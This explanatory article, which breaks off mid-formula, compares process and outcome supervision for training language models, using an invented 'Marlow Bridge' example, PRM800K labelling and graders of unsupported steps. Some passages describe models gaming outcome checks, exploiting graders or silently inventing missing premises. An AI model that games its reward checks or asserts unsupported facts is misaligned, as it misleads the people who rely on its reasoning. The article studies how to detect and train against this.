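# Penalising unsupported reasoning steps when training language models

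## Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

Process supervision trains a language model by grading each step of its written solutions. Outcome supervision, which is more common, grades only the final answer. A model can reach a right answer through an unsupported step, such as an invented date, and training on answers alone then makes that step more likely. Since 2022, researchers have tried to find and penalise such steps using feedback on the reasoning itself.

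A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a program draws one. Many models write out intermediate work, called the chain of thought, before answering. Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chain of thought can run to thousands of tokens on harder problems. A step is one unit of the chain of thought, usually a line or a sentence.

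The chain of thought may not record the computation that produced the answer. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, caution that most of the reasoning happens inside the network's activations, whatever the model writes down. Grading a step therefore assesses only the written text. This is still valuable to a reader who has to rely on that text, but it does not verify how the model reached its answer.

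### How reinforcement learning changes a model

In reinforcement learning, a model (the policy) attempts a task, and each complete attempt (a rollout) receives a score (the reward). Training then adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Sometimes a simple program can compute the reward by comparing the answer with a reference. When no program can do this, developers use a reward model, a second network trained on labelled examples to predict the score.

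Lambert reduces the adjustment to one line:

$$\text{change in } \theta \;\propto\; \Psi_t \times \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(\text{token}_t \mid \text{text before it})$$

Here $\theta$ is the policy's parameters, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the policy gives to the token at position $t$ after all the text before it. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make the token more probable. $\Psi_t$ is a number that measures how well things went. The update makes the token more likely in that context if $\Psi_t$ is positive, and less likely if it is negative. The most important questions here are where $\Psi_t$ comes from and whether its value can differ between steps.

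### What each kind of supervision rewards

Under outcome supervision the reward is a function of the final answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, writes it as

$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = \mathbf{1}\{\text{Verifier}(x, y) = \text{correct}\}$$

which equals 1 when a checking program accepts answer $y$ to question $x$, and 0 otherwise. In mathematics the program can be very crude. A short pattern-matching rule pulls the number out of the response, in Lambert's words, "regardless of how the model arrived at it". For code, unit tests do the same job. Nobody has to read the reasoning, which makes the method cheap enough to run on a very large scale. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models to use it successfully, and the rest of the industry soon followed.

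Process supervision scores the steps $z_1, \dots, z_T$ and adds up the results:

$$R_{\text{proc}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T, \qquad r_t = \text{grade of } z_t \text{ given } x \text{ and } z_1, \dots, z_{t-1}$$

Each term depends on the question and every step up to that point, because a grader needs both to judge whether the latest step follows from what came before. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes this feedback as denser, but harder to collect and easier for a model to exploit if the designers specify the scores badly.

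Reward models can also be trained on either kind of feedback. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from solutions labelled only by whether the answer is right, and in the usual design every token of a solution carries that label. An error in the reasoning therefore affects an ORM's training labels only if it makes the answer wrong. A process reward model (PRM) learns from a separate label on each step.

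### An invented example: the Marlow Bridge

The following case is invented. A model receives this passage: "The Marlow Bridge opened in 1931. Its architect, Ines Holt, was born in 1890." The question asks what age Holt reached in the year work on the bridge began. The grader's reference answer is 38. The model writes:

1. The bridge opened in 1931.
2. A bridge this size takes three years to build, so work began in 1928.
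3. Holt was born in 1890.
4. 1928 minus 1890 is 38.

The answer matches the reference, but the passage contains nothing about how long construction took, or even about the size of the bridge. Step 2 may be true, but the model had no grounds for it.

Suppose the model attempts this question four times during training, and only its answers are rewarded. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), an algorithm popular for reasoning tasks, turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation. Here the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43.

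| Attempt | Final answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumes three years of building | 38 | 1 | +1.73 |
| Assumes two years of building | 39 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Treats 1931 as the year work began | 41 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Writes that the passage gives no starting date | none | 0 | −0.58 |

GRPO then applies an attempt's advantage to every token in it. In the successful attempt, the three-year guess gets +1.73, the same as the opening date, which the model copied correctly from the passage. The only attempt that described the passage accurately gets the same negative advantage as the two failed guesses.

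Some algorithms do give different tokens different credit. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains an extra network to predict, at each point in the text, how much reward is still to come, and a token earns credit when that prediction rises. This credit still depends on reaching the answer, so it doesn't solve the problem in the Marlow case and may make it worse. The chance of ending at 38 is about one in four before step 2 and close to certain after it, so with an accurate predictor, most of the credit would go to the unsupported guess and hardly any to the opening date.

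Outcome supervision should discourage a particular lucky guess, but it does much less to discourage guessing. Reinforcement learning, as Lambert describes it, raises the likelihood of behaviours that correlate with correct answers. A guess of "three years" would be wrong for plenty of other bridges, so it is fair to argue that luck averages out and the habit of writing "three years" should weaken. But unless some training questions have "the passage does not give this" as their reference answer, an attempt that admits the gap is never rewarded, while a guess that is right one time in ten sometimes is. Repetition makes this worse, because this kind of training can pass over the same few questions hundreds or thousands of times, and a guess that matched the reference once will match it again on every pass.

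Grading each step lets the update treat steps in the same attempt differently. A grader that compares each step with the passage can approve steps 1 and 3 and reject step 2, so that $\Psi_t$ is positive on the tokens of the two facts from the passage and negative on those of the three-year guess. A grader could defend either mark for step 4, because the subtraction is right but one of the numbers in it is not established. The attempt that admitted the gap can now also earn credit for a sentence that is plainly true of the passage.

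### How often right answers contain wrong steps

Real models produce cases much like this one. Uesato and colleagues show a solution, chosen because it was bad, to a problem that asks how many face masks a man uses every two days if he changes his mask twice on each of three daily outings. The model correctly works out that he uses six masks a day, then writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies six by two to get the correct answer, 12. A reward based only on the final answer would give this solution full credit despite the false statement.

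Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, measured how common the mismatch is. They sampled 1,000 solutions to mathematics problems from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model, with its extended thinking mode off, and graded every step separately. In solutions with the right answer, 18.2% of steps (350 of 1,928) were wrong, and half of these solutions (194 of 388) contained at least one wrong step. In solutions with the wrong answer, 49.9% of steps (1,622 of 3,252) were correct, and training on answers alone would have discouraged all of these correct steps.

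The second figure is larger, and it suggests that outcome supervision has a problem besides lucky guesses. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) calls this problem credit assignment. To learn from a failed solution, a reward model has to work out where the solution went wrong. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so a label saying that another one failed adds little information. Step labels show where the error is and how many steps before it were sound.

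The 18.2% figure comes from one small model on one set of mathematics problems, and stronger models may well do better. It also counts wrong steps of every sort, not just unsupported assumptions like the three-year guess. Still, about half of this model's right answers had at least one wrong step behind them, so the bridge example is not a rare exception.

### Best-of-N selection

Step grades can be used without changing the model's parameters. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N solutions to the same problem, a grader scores each one, and the system keeps the solution with the highest score. Lambert notes that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computation on a single query, often rely on related techniques.

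To rank whole solutions with a PRM, the system has to combine the step scores into one number. Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the individual steps are correct, which gives an estimate of the probability that all of them are. Suppose a PRM scores the four Marlow steps at 0.98, 0.10, 0.99 and 0.95. The product is about 0.09, mainly because of the second step's low score. The attempt that reports the missing date has two steps, scored at 0.98 and 0.95, so its product is about 0.93 and it is selected.

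Researchers commonly judge a reward model by how often the solutions it ranks highest have the right final answer. By that measure, the result here would be a failure, because the winning attempt does not reach 38. Best-of-N results of this kind are good evidence on whether step grades help a system find right answers, but much weaker evidence on whether the grades remove unsupported steps, because a solution that reaches the right answer by guessing counts as a success.

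Selection and training are also easy to confuse. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) announced a model trained by "rewarding each correct step of reasoning". In the paper behind the announcement, the step labels trained only the reward model. Lightman and colleagues deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, and compared their graders by best-of-N. It is reasonable to want a better grader before training a policy against it, but the policy might still learn to raise its scores from the grader in ways that selection from a fixed model would not reveal.

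Selection becomes training if developers fine-tune the model on the solutions that selection kept, a procedure known as rejection sampling. The choice of grader then matters just as it does in reinforcement learning. A filter that keeps every solution with the right answer will keep the Marlow solution, and the model will learn to imitate all four lines of it.

### Where the idea came from

Stuhlmüller and Byun, of the research organisation Ought, argued for supervising process in their post *The spectrum* (2022). They credited any new ideas in it mainly to Paul Christiano and Jon Uesato. Later that year, Uesato led the DeepMind paper on math word problems, which its authors believed was the first empirical work to discuss the distinction between feedback on answers and feedback on steps. OpenAI followed in 2023 with a larger set of human step labels and harder problems.

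Ought had two reasons for favouring feedback on steps. The first was that for tasks such as long-range forecasting or policy advice, outcomes arrive too late to use as feedback, so only the reasoning can be graded. The post compares this with the James Webb Space Telescope. Engineers had no series of similar telescopes to go by, but they expected it to work because they understood its parts and its deployment plan. The second reason was that a capable enough system will learn to game any measure of outcomes. The three-year guess is a very mild case of this, since the step's only merit is that it satisfies the check.

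The same post acknowledged that training a whole system end to end can almost always do better on any single metric, and that this approach had already displaced more structured systems in vision and language. The later success of answer-only rewards in reasoning models fits that pattern. But mathematics is the field best suited to outcome supervision, as Uesato and colleagues pointed out, because a wrong step in a calculation usually makes the answer wrong. In other fields, a bad step may not affect the answer, or may even improve it.

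How far step-level feedback can improve on answer-only training depends on three things. The first is whether the feedback can target the faulty step without affecting the sound steps around it. The second is the cost of the labels, since checking an answer takes a line of code but checking a step can take an expert. The third is whether the approach works outside mathematics. OpenAI said in 2023 that nobody yet knew how well its results would carry over to other fields.

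## When a reasoning step counts as unsupported

A grader can only target faulty steps once someone has defined what counts as a fault. Many step labels only mark a step as good or bad, and a bad mark can stand for at least four different problems. In the Marlow Bridge case, "1931 minus 1890 is 51" would be false. "Holt was born in 1895" would contradict the passage, but could still be true because passages can contain misprints. "A bridge this size takes three years to build" is unsupported because nothing available to the model establishes it, though it may be true. "1931 was not a leap year" would be true but useless.

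A reasoning step can be unsupported without being false, though it is easy to confuse the two. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (You, Xue and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a few sentences about a woman called Sarah getting ready for a run. The claim "Sarah lives in Philadelphia" does not follow from those sentences, but they don't contradict it either.

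Graders treat such steps differently. In *SAFE* (2026), which checks answers that combine facts from several passages, a language model first decides whether a step is useful and relevant. It then marks a factual step "Contradictory" if it conflicts with the passage, and "Unsupported" if the passage does not contain the fact. The verifier in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) is more lenient. It counts domain knowledge missing from the passage as "not applicable", never as inaccurate. The Marlow guess could pass this check if the verifier treated the three-year building time as domain knowledge and the year 1928 as a valid inference from it.

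An unsupported step can still be true. In *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024) collected 1,002 answers from three language models. Annotators compared each factual step with up to three paragraphs from Wikipedia and found 38.6% of these steps unsupported. The researchers checked 40 of the unsupported steps by hand and found that 21 were true and 19 were false.

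A penalty on all 40 steps would therefore have hit 21 true ones. This isn't always a mistake, because a model with no grounds for a statement is only lucky if it is true. But for six of the 21, the search had returned irrelevant paragraphs. For another 13, the paragraph was relevant but the reader also needed some background knowledge, such as what the initials ACM stand for. Few developers would want to train a model not to write steps like these.

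### Support from the source and from earlier steps

A step can get its support from the question or from earlier steps. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) calls the first kind of support groundedness and the second validity. Its example is the false step "Albert Einstein died in 1965". If the question gives 1955 as the year of death, the step is ungrounded. If earlier steps give his birth year as 1879 and his age at death as 76, the step is invalid.

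Many papers use the word "faithful" for both kinds of support. Others use it to mean that the written reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer. A step can be faithful to its source without reflecting that computation, so a result about "faithful reasoning" is hard to interpret without knowing which meaning applies.

Jacovi and colleagues had annotators judge the two kinds of support separately and, when judging one, assume the other was correct. One of their examples gives the population of Texas as 39.53 million and that of California as 39.24 million, then concludes that Texas has more people. The Texas figure is wrong, but the conclusion counts as logically correct because it follows from the two numbers.

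By these standards, 87.5% of the logical steps were correct, but only 43.8% of the factual steps had full support. About 77% of the answers contained a factual step without full support, and 18.5% contained a logical error. Imperfect search inflates the 77% figure, as does the inclusion of estimation questions that Wikipedia was unlikely to answer. Even so, the gap is large enough to suggest that missing support is more common than faulty logic when questions depend on facts about the world. Checking for support may also require a different grader from checking logic, since the small entailment checker in this study was the best of the models at judging support from a paragraph and the worst at judging logic.

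Annotators also disagreed about how much a step may take for granted. The researchers set aside the answers on which too few annotators agreed, and found that world knowledge was the most common complication in the disputed factual steps, affecting about a quarter of them. No one expects a source for the claim that a decade has ten years. It is less clear whether a claim about how long a bridge usually takes to build needs one, and an engineer and a schoolteacher might well disagree.

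### Valid steps that rest on a bad premise

Step 4 of the Marlow solution is hard to label because its arithmetic is right but it uses the guessed date. Researchers have dealt with steps like this in several ways.

*AudioProcessBench* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning about sound recordings, labels a step by how it uses the earlier error. A step that only restates the reasoning so far can still count as correct, but one that treats the error as fact and builds on it counts as incorrect, usually with the same error type as the original mistake. If a solution wrongly reports a dog's bark and later chooses an answer because of the bark, both steps have the same root fault. Step 4 of the Marlow solution would be incorrect under this rule.

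Other papers leave open whether a step counts as unsupported when it follows correctly from an earlier mistake. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) describes a solution that drops a pair of brackets from a logical expression and then evaluates the altered expression correctly. The researchers considered the correctness of the later steps undefined, and cut every solution off after its first incorrect step. The formal definition in *Verify to Amplify* (2026) allows a verifier to output anything once an earlier step is faulty.

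A further option is to label the prefix, meaning the question and every step so far, instead of the single step. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, write the label of the prefix ending at step $t$ as $y_t$, which is 1 if the prefix contains an error and 0 if it does not. It follows that

$$y_{t+1} \ge y_t$$

because adding a step to a faulty prefix cannot remove the fault. If step 2 counts as an error, the Marlow solution gets the labels 0, 1, 1, 1. Nobody has to decide whether step 4 is "really" correct, because its label describes everything up to that point.

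This convenience makes it harder to penalise particular steps. Step 3's prefix is labelled as faulty even though the step copies Holt's birth year accurately from the passage. A trainer can find the first error where the label changes from 0 to 1, but the labels don't show which later steps are wrong. If the model had also got Holt's birth year wrong in step 3, the sequence would still be 0, 1, 1, 1.

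### Four definitions and an entailment check

Researchers train on labels collected under quite different instructions. Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind showed annotators a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a "major mistake". A step had a major mistake if the information in it was incorrect, or if the model could no longer reach the correct solution without undoing the step. The researchers then labelled all the steps before the marked one as correct and the rest as incorrect, so these are prefix labels.

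For PRM800K, OpenAI's set of 800,000 step labels, a step had to meet a higher standard. Lightman and colleagues used the labels positive, neutral and negative, which appear in the full instructions as Great, Okay and Bad. A Great step had to be correct, appropriate, insightful and verifiable within about 30 seconds. Labellers could use a calculator for simple sums or quickly look up a theorem. If they felt they needed paper and pencil, they were to mark the step Bad, because the model had not explained it well enough.

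A negative label in PRM800K can mark either a false step or a true step that is too hard for the reader to follow. Steps that were true but useless were labelled neutral. In one published example, a labeller gave a neutral mark to a line that only restated the goal of finding the largest number that divides both $20!$ and 200,000. Scoring whole solutions worked best when neutral steps counted as positive, so a useless step did not lower a solution's score. Labellers stopped at the first negative step.

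Jia and colleagues count a step as erroneous if its conclusion is false or does not follow from the preceding context. The second condition covers unsupported assumptions, including guesses that happen to be true.

Value-based labels measure whether the right answer is still reachable from a given point in the solution, or how likely the model is to reach it, usually by letting a model finish the solution many times. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the literature uses "process reward model" both for graders that estimate this chance and for graders that judge whether a step is correct.

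The table applies each definition to the Marlow solution. It also includes an entailment checker that compares each step with the passage alone. The chances in the value row are based on the earlier assumption that about one in four attempts ends at 38.

| Definition | Step 1: opened in 1931 | Step 2: three years to build, so 1928 | Step 3: Holt born in 1890 | Step 4: 1928 − 1890 = 38 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
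| First major mistake | Correct | Correct, if the annotator accepts 1928 | Correct | Correct |
| PRM800K instructions | Neutral or positive | Negative: no way to verify it | No label | No label |
| False or does not follow (prefix label) | No error | Error | Error | Error |
| Chance of reaching 38 | About 1 in 4 | Near certain | Near certain | Certain |
| Entailment from the passage | Supported | Neutral | Supported | Neutral |

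The major-mistake test depends heavily on the annotator. Someone who reads "incorrect" as "not established" would reject step 2, but an annotator with a reference solution ending in 38 has little reason to object to a step that leads to that answer. The value-based label is worse for identifying unsupported steps because, as with PPO, it would give most of the credit to the guess.

The entailment checker labels a step "neutral" when the passage neither supports nor contradicts it, which is different from what OpenAI means by "neutral". A developer still has to decide whether to penalise such a step. The checker's verdict on step 4 also depends on whether it receives the earlier steps along with the passage. If it does, 1928 becomes one of its premises and step 4 counts as supported.

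Lee and Hockenmaier compared published scores for graders built on the same base model. Graders trained on value-based labels were much worse at finding incorrect steps than those trained on correctness labels. A grader trained on examples filtered by both criteria performed well, so value-based labels can still be useful alongside a check on correctness.

### Linking each step to its premises

A grader can judge step 4 better if it knows which earlier steps the subtraction relies on. Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025), in *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, define the premises of a step as the smallest set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it. The premises of step 4 are steps 2 and 3. No set of earlier steps is enough to verify step 2, because the opening year alone cannot establish when work began.

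The method has three stages. First, a language model lists the premises of each step. Next, it checks the step's calculation in isolation and checks whether the step is logically consistent with its premises. Finally, a program follows the links between steps and their premises to find steps that passed both checks but have a faulty premise. It marks these as accumulation errors to distinguish them from steps that contain a mistake of their own.

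The researchers tested this on solutions to mathematics problems, with reference labels from OpenAI's o1-preview model. They checked 71 of these labels by hand and disagreed with five of the error labels. The table gives the percentage of steps that two graders classified correctly in wrong-answer solutions to grade-school problems.

| Grader and what it saw | Correct steps | Steps with their own error | Accumulation errors |
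|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8 | 60.9 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises it had identified | 88.8 | 75.3 | 57.5 |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8 | 48.2 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4o, premises it had identified | 94.2 | 55.1 | 44.9 |

The biggest gain is on accumulation errors, and some of it probably comes from splitting the work between the model and the program. When the model was given the whole solution, it had to identify sound steps that rested on a bad one. With links in place, it only had to find the bad step, and the program identified the steps that rested on it. However, accuracy on correct steps fell, by eight percentage points for Llama. In training, those extra false alarms would penalise sound reasoning.

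Both graders are 2024 models, and newer ones may need less help. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) uses GPT-5 to build similar links, and counts the question as step 0 so a step can draw support directly from it. But premise links may not catch the Marlow guess if the grader checks for consistency, because three years of building is consistent with an opening in 1931. A grader that applied the test literally would pass step 2, and step 4 would then have no faulty premise.

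You and colleagues test for entailment instead, and let a step count as a premise only to the extent that the grader trusts it. Their method, ARES, gives the $k$-th step after the $n$ statements in the question the score

$$\tau_k = \sum_{\alpha} \mathcal{E}\big(C(\alpha),\, C_{n+k}\big) \cdot \Pr[\alpha]$$

Here $C_{n+k}$ is the step, $\alpha$ is one way of choosing which earlier statements to keep, $C(\alpha)$ is the set of statements kept, and $\mathcal{E}$ is the probability, according to an entailment model, that this set establishes the step. Suppose the model gives step 2 of the Marlow solution a probability of 0.10. The year 1928 is then kept as a premise 10% of the time. If step 4 scores 0.99 with it and 0.02 without it, its overall score is 0.10 × 0.99 + 0.90 × 0.02, or about 0.12. Step 3 doesn't depend on the guess, so it keeps its high score.

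Summing over every possible choice of premises would take far too long, so ARES samples them. It goes through the solution in order and keeps each step with a probability equal to its entailment score. It repeats this process many times and averages the results. By the paper's formula, 254 passes are enough to estimate all four Marlow scores to within 0.1 with 95% confidence.

The evidence for ARES is mixed. It reached an F1 score of 90.3% on very long synthetic chains, a gain of 27.6 points (F1 combines the share of errors found with the share of flagged steps that were errors). On PRMBench, which modifies real solutions from PRM800K, a language model that read the whole solution did about as well as ARES when both used GPT-4o-mini (0.643 against 0.640 for ARES) and better when both used Qwen3-4B (0.675 against 0.636). ARES's extra work seems to help mainly when a chain is long and one error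 spreads through it.

### Suppositions that need no support

Good reasoning often includes statements that nothing supports. The standard proof that $\sqrt{2}$ is irrational starts by supposing that it is a fraction, then derives a contradiction and rejects the supposition. A grader that tested every sentence for truth would wrongly penalise the supposition because it is false.

OpenAI's instructions to labellers include an example in which a model has to solve $x^2 + x = 0$. The model rewrites the equation as $x(x+1) = 0$, then writes that if $x$ is not 0, we can divide by $x$ to get $x + 1 = 0$. The labeller may mark this step good, since nothing in it is wrong. The next step, which gives the answer as $x = -1$, is bad because it drops the condition that $x$ is not 0, and the model never considered the case $x = 0$.

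The model could repair the Marlow guess in the same way. "If construction took three years, work began in 1928 and Holt reached 38 that year" is a supported step because the conclusion follows from the condition. The model would still have to keep the condition in its final answer.

One way to handle suppositions is to label them. In *VeryTrace* (2026), each step carries a tag such as ASSUME, DEDUCE or COMPUTE. A program recalculates the COMPUTE steps, and a language model checks whether each DEDUCE step follows from its stated premises. An ASSUME step only has to be consistent with the problem. This is a sensible test for a supposition, but a model could tag the three-year guess as an assumption, pass the check, and still give 38 as an unconditional answer.

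Consistency checks are better at catching contradictions than at catching unsupported steps. In an example from *SymStep* (2026), a model solving a logic puzzle establishes that Adam is the engineer, then lists him as the teacher in its answer. The method would catch this conflict because it compares each new deduction with those it has already accepted. It would not reject the three-year guess, which doesn't conflict with any earlier deduction.

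Unsupported steps are harder to identify in the output of modern reasoning models, because these models try out ideas and abandon them. Lee and Hockenmaier warn that existing methods were not designed for text with hesitation, backtracking and tentative assumptions. If a model makes a mistake and then writes "Wait, this reasoning is not correct", the correction may score badly because it contradicts an earlier step. Prefix labels have a similar problem, because an error stays in the prefix even after the model has retracted it. For simplicity, Jia and colleagues leave self-correction out of their main account and treat it separately. OpenAI's labellers, however, could rate a step Great for pointing out an earlier mistake.

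### Whether models notice a missing premise

Some researchers study unsupported assumptions by taking a problem with a definite answer and removing a fact that the solution requires. Since they know what is missing, they can see whether a model notices the gap or fills it with an assumption.

*Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) applied this approach to two standard sets of mathematics problems. In its sample responses, models without extended reasoning soon noted that information was missing, and either declined to answer or asked for more. Reasoning models wrote very long responses and answered anyway, in one case by adding an assumption. The samples are too few to show how common this was, and the models are now old, but one would expect this pattern from training that never rewards a model for saying that information is missing.

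Noticing that information is missing and acting on it are separate abilities. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) tests them separately, checking whether the response identifies the missing condition and whether it withholds a final answer. A model could write that the passage gives no starting date, then assume three years anyway and answer 38, which would pass the first test and fail the second. Step labels suit this case well because a grader can approve the sentence about the missing date and reject the assumption that follows it.

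*Ask, Condition or Abstain* (2026) goes further and ranks the ways of responding. Its benchmark has 274 problems, all checked by people, with six kinds of alteration. It sorts responses into five types, shown here with Marlow versions:

| Type of response | Marlow version |
|---|---|
| Silent hallucination | "Holt was 38." |
| Explicit assumption | "Assuming three years of building, Holt was 38." |
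| Abstention | "I cannot answer this." |
| Conditional answer | "Holt's age was 41 minus the number of years the work took." |
| Asking | "When did work on the bridge begin?" |

The researchers prefer a clarifying question or a conditional answer to a general refusal, and they penalise definite answers that lack support. If the user cannot supply the date, the conditional answer is the most informative of the five because it uses both facts in the passage without adding invented ones. For simplicity, it counts in whole calendar years.

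A step can also be wrong because it reports a fact as missing when the passage contains it. *SAFE* treats this as a separate error type, "Information Miss". Without such a check, a model could avoid penalties for unsupported claims by declaring every passage incomplete.

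## What human step labels cost and what they buy

Once a team has chosen a definition, people have to apply it to each step of real solutions. DeepMind and OpenAI have both described paying people to do this for mathematics. DeepMind collected about 10,000 step labels in 2022, and OpenAI collected more than a million in 2023.

### DeepMind's 1,560 solutions

Uesato and colleagues had a small budget, so they focused on word problems where the model's most common answer was wrong. They had annotators read three of the model's solutions to each problem.

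Finding good annotators was hard. The researchers chose test solutions in which three of them had agreed on the first major mistake, and candidates had to find the mistake in at least three out of four. Only 21 of the 91 candidates joined the project. The researchers then collected duplicate annotations for a fifth of the problems. They threw out all the work of the four annotators who agreed with their colleagues less than 75% of the time. This removed 21% of the data and left 1,560 solutions to 530 problems, with 9,856 step labels.

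That last number overstates the annotators' work. They marked only the first major mistake in each solution, so each decision produced about six labels.

On the remaining data, annotators agreed on the first wrong step 92% of the time. This figure is slightly inflated, because the team measured agreement on the same duplicated problems it had used to remove annotators. Agreement was a bigger concern for solutions with right answers, which the team used for evaluation. Annotators only had to judge whether the reasoning as a whole was correct, and they agreed 87% of the time, but their Cohen's kappa (0 for chance agreement, 1 for perfect agreement) was only 0.34, compared with 0.915 on the training problems. Agreement of 87% with a kappa of 0.34 implies that chance alone would have produced about 80% agreement, presumably because most of the solutions were sound.

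Uesato and colleagues suggest that a solution with a wrong answer often contains one clear mistake, while errors behind a right answer can be more subtle. The Marlow solution reaches a right answer through faulty reasoning. These results suggest that people spot errors in such solutions much less consistently. A developer who wanted reliable labels for them would probably need several readers per solution.

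The team also asked annotators to rewrite each faulty step, but found it difficult to explain exactly what it wanted. Some rewrites stayed too close to the reference solution when the model had been following a different, valid approach. The team also had no easy way to measure agreement between two rewrites, so it kept only the labels.

### OpenAI's PRM800K

OpenAI also started with a more complex labelling task and later simplified it. In the first phase, labellers rated several possible next steps at each point in a solution, and could write their own if all of them were bad. Lightman and colleagues found this cumbersome. The options were often repetitive, and some solutions contained long runs of reasonable steps that made little progress. This phase produced about 40,000 labels, or 5% of the final set. In the second phase, labellers read complete solutions that the model had already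 written.

OpenAI checked labellers' work against gold labels, in which its researchers had marked the steps that a labeller could reasonably call incorrect. Labellers had to match these at least 75% of the time on 30 screening questions. Each later round of work included another 10 to 20 such questions, served at random. The team used the results to remove labellers whose quality had fallen too far and to write teaching material about common mistakes. Labellers could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, because OpenAI did not want to bias them towards one method.

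OpenAI collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. It dropped the quality-control labels and those from tasks that a labeller could not finish, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. OpenAI therefore trained its grader without about a quarter of the labels it had collected, compared with about a fifth for DeepMind.

### Getting more from each label

OpenAI used three methods to make labelling more efficient. The simplest was to stop at the first bad step. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step 3, the labeller doesn't have to read the other seven. Lightman and colleagues point out that this takes about as much work as judging whole solutions, because without an answer to check against, a labeller has to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct. First-error labelling is now the default in at least one annotation tool. According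 to its documentation, *Process Supervision (PRM Labeling)*, a single click on the first wrong step also marks every earlier step correct.

OpenAI also chose which solutions to label. It showed people "convincing wrong-answer solutions", which had a wrong final answer but a high score from the current PRM. The PRM must have misjudged at least one step in each of these, so labelling them was likely to improve it much more than labelling solutions with obvious errors. Because of this selection, only 13.2% of the solutions in the second phase reached the correct answer.

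Lightman and colleagues used a simulation to measure the benefit of selecting which solutions to label, because repeating the human labelling would have been too expensive. A small PRM scored 1,000 solutions to each problem. The researchers then built a training set in which 80% of the solutions were the highest-scoring ones with wrong answers and 20% were the highest-scoring of the rest. A large PRM trained on the human labels graded these solutions in place of people. It took about 2.6 times as many randomly chosen solutions to train a new grader equally well.

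The saving in human time could be smaller. A convincing error probably takes a person longer to find than an obvious one, but a PRM grades both equally quickly. In a talk that OpenAI published in 2023, Hunter Lightman described the graders trained on selected solutions as "a little bit better, but not a lot better" than those trained on random ones.

The third method was to retrain the PRM between the ten rounds so that each round targeted its latest weaknesses. There is no good evidence that this helped. When the researchers retrained the selecting model in their simulation, the process became unstable for reasons they could not identify, and the resulting graders were no better.

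### An estimate of the price

Neither paper reports what its labels cost. Uesato and colleagues state only that DeepMind's policy is to pay at least a living wage. Lightman said in the talk that a million labels were "very expensive" and that his team had only one attempt at the full process.

OpenAI's instructions set a limit of about 30 seconds per step. At that speed, 800,000 labels would take about 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person. Including the discarded labels raises the estimate to about 9,000 hours, which still leaves out training and breaks. Many steps need only a few seconds, but in a sample record that OpenAI published, a labeller spent 278 seconds on seven ratings, or about 40 seconds each, so 30 seconds may not be far off.

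The total scales in a simple way:

$$\text{hours} = \frac{\text{solutions} \times \text{steps read per solution} \times \text{seconds per step}}{3{,}600}$$

The table applies this to 75,000 solutions. The wages, the 100-step solutions and the three minutes per step are assumptions chosen to show how the cost grows. The wages are not market rates.

| Scenario | Steps read per solution | Time per step | Hours | Assumed wage | Cost |
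|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | About 11 | 30 seconds | 6,700 | $25 | $170,000 |
| Long chains of thought | 100 | 30 seconds | 62,500 | $25 | $1.6 million |
| Specialist labellers | About 11 | 3 minutes | 40,000 | $150 | $6 million |
| Specialists and long chains | 100 | 3 minutes | 375,000 | $150 | $56 million |

The last row shows the cost a developer might face in a field such as medicine or law if specialists had to check every step of a modern reasoning model's output. Few developers would label that much. Checking 1,560 solutions, the number in DeepMind's work, would cost about $1.2 million, or three times that if three people read each solution.

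However, non-specialists can identify some unsupported claims. Any reader can see, for example, that the Marlow passage contains nothing about how long construction took. Labels are much cheaper when annotators check whether a step appears in a source than when they check whether it is true.

### Whether answers alone could be enough

Since answers are easy to check, a developer might prefer to collect far more of them and use the training algorithm to identify which steps were at fault. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that this can work almost as well as step labels under certain conditions.

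A solution can be modelled as $H$ steps, each with its own reward. Process supervision records the reward for every step, while outcome supervision records only the total. One method searches a set of candidate reward functions for the one whose step rewards add up most closely to the recorded totals. A training algorithm can then use these estimated step rewards as if a person had supplied them.

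Let $J(\pi)$ be the average total reward that a policy $\pi$ really earns, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ the average it earns according to the estimated rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor, the gap between them satisfies

$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C \cdot \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

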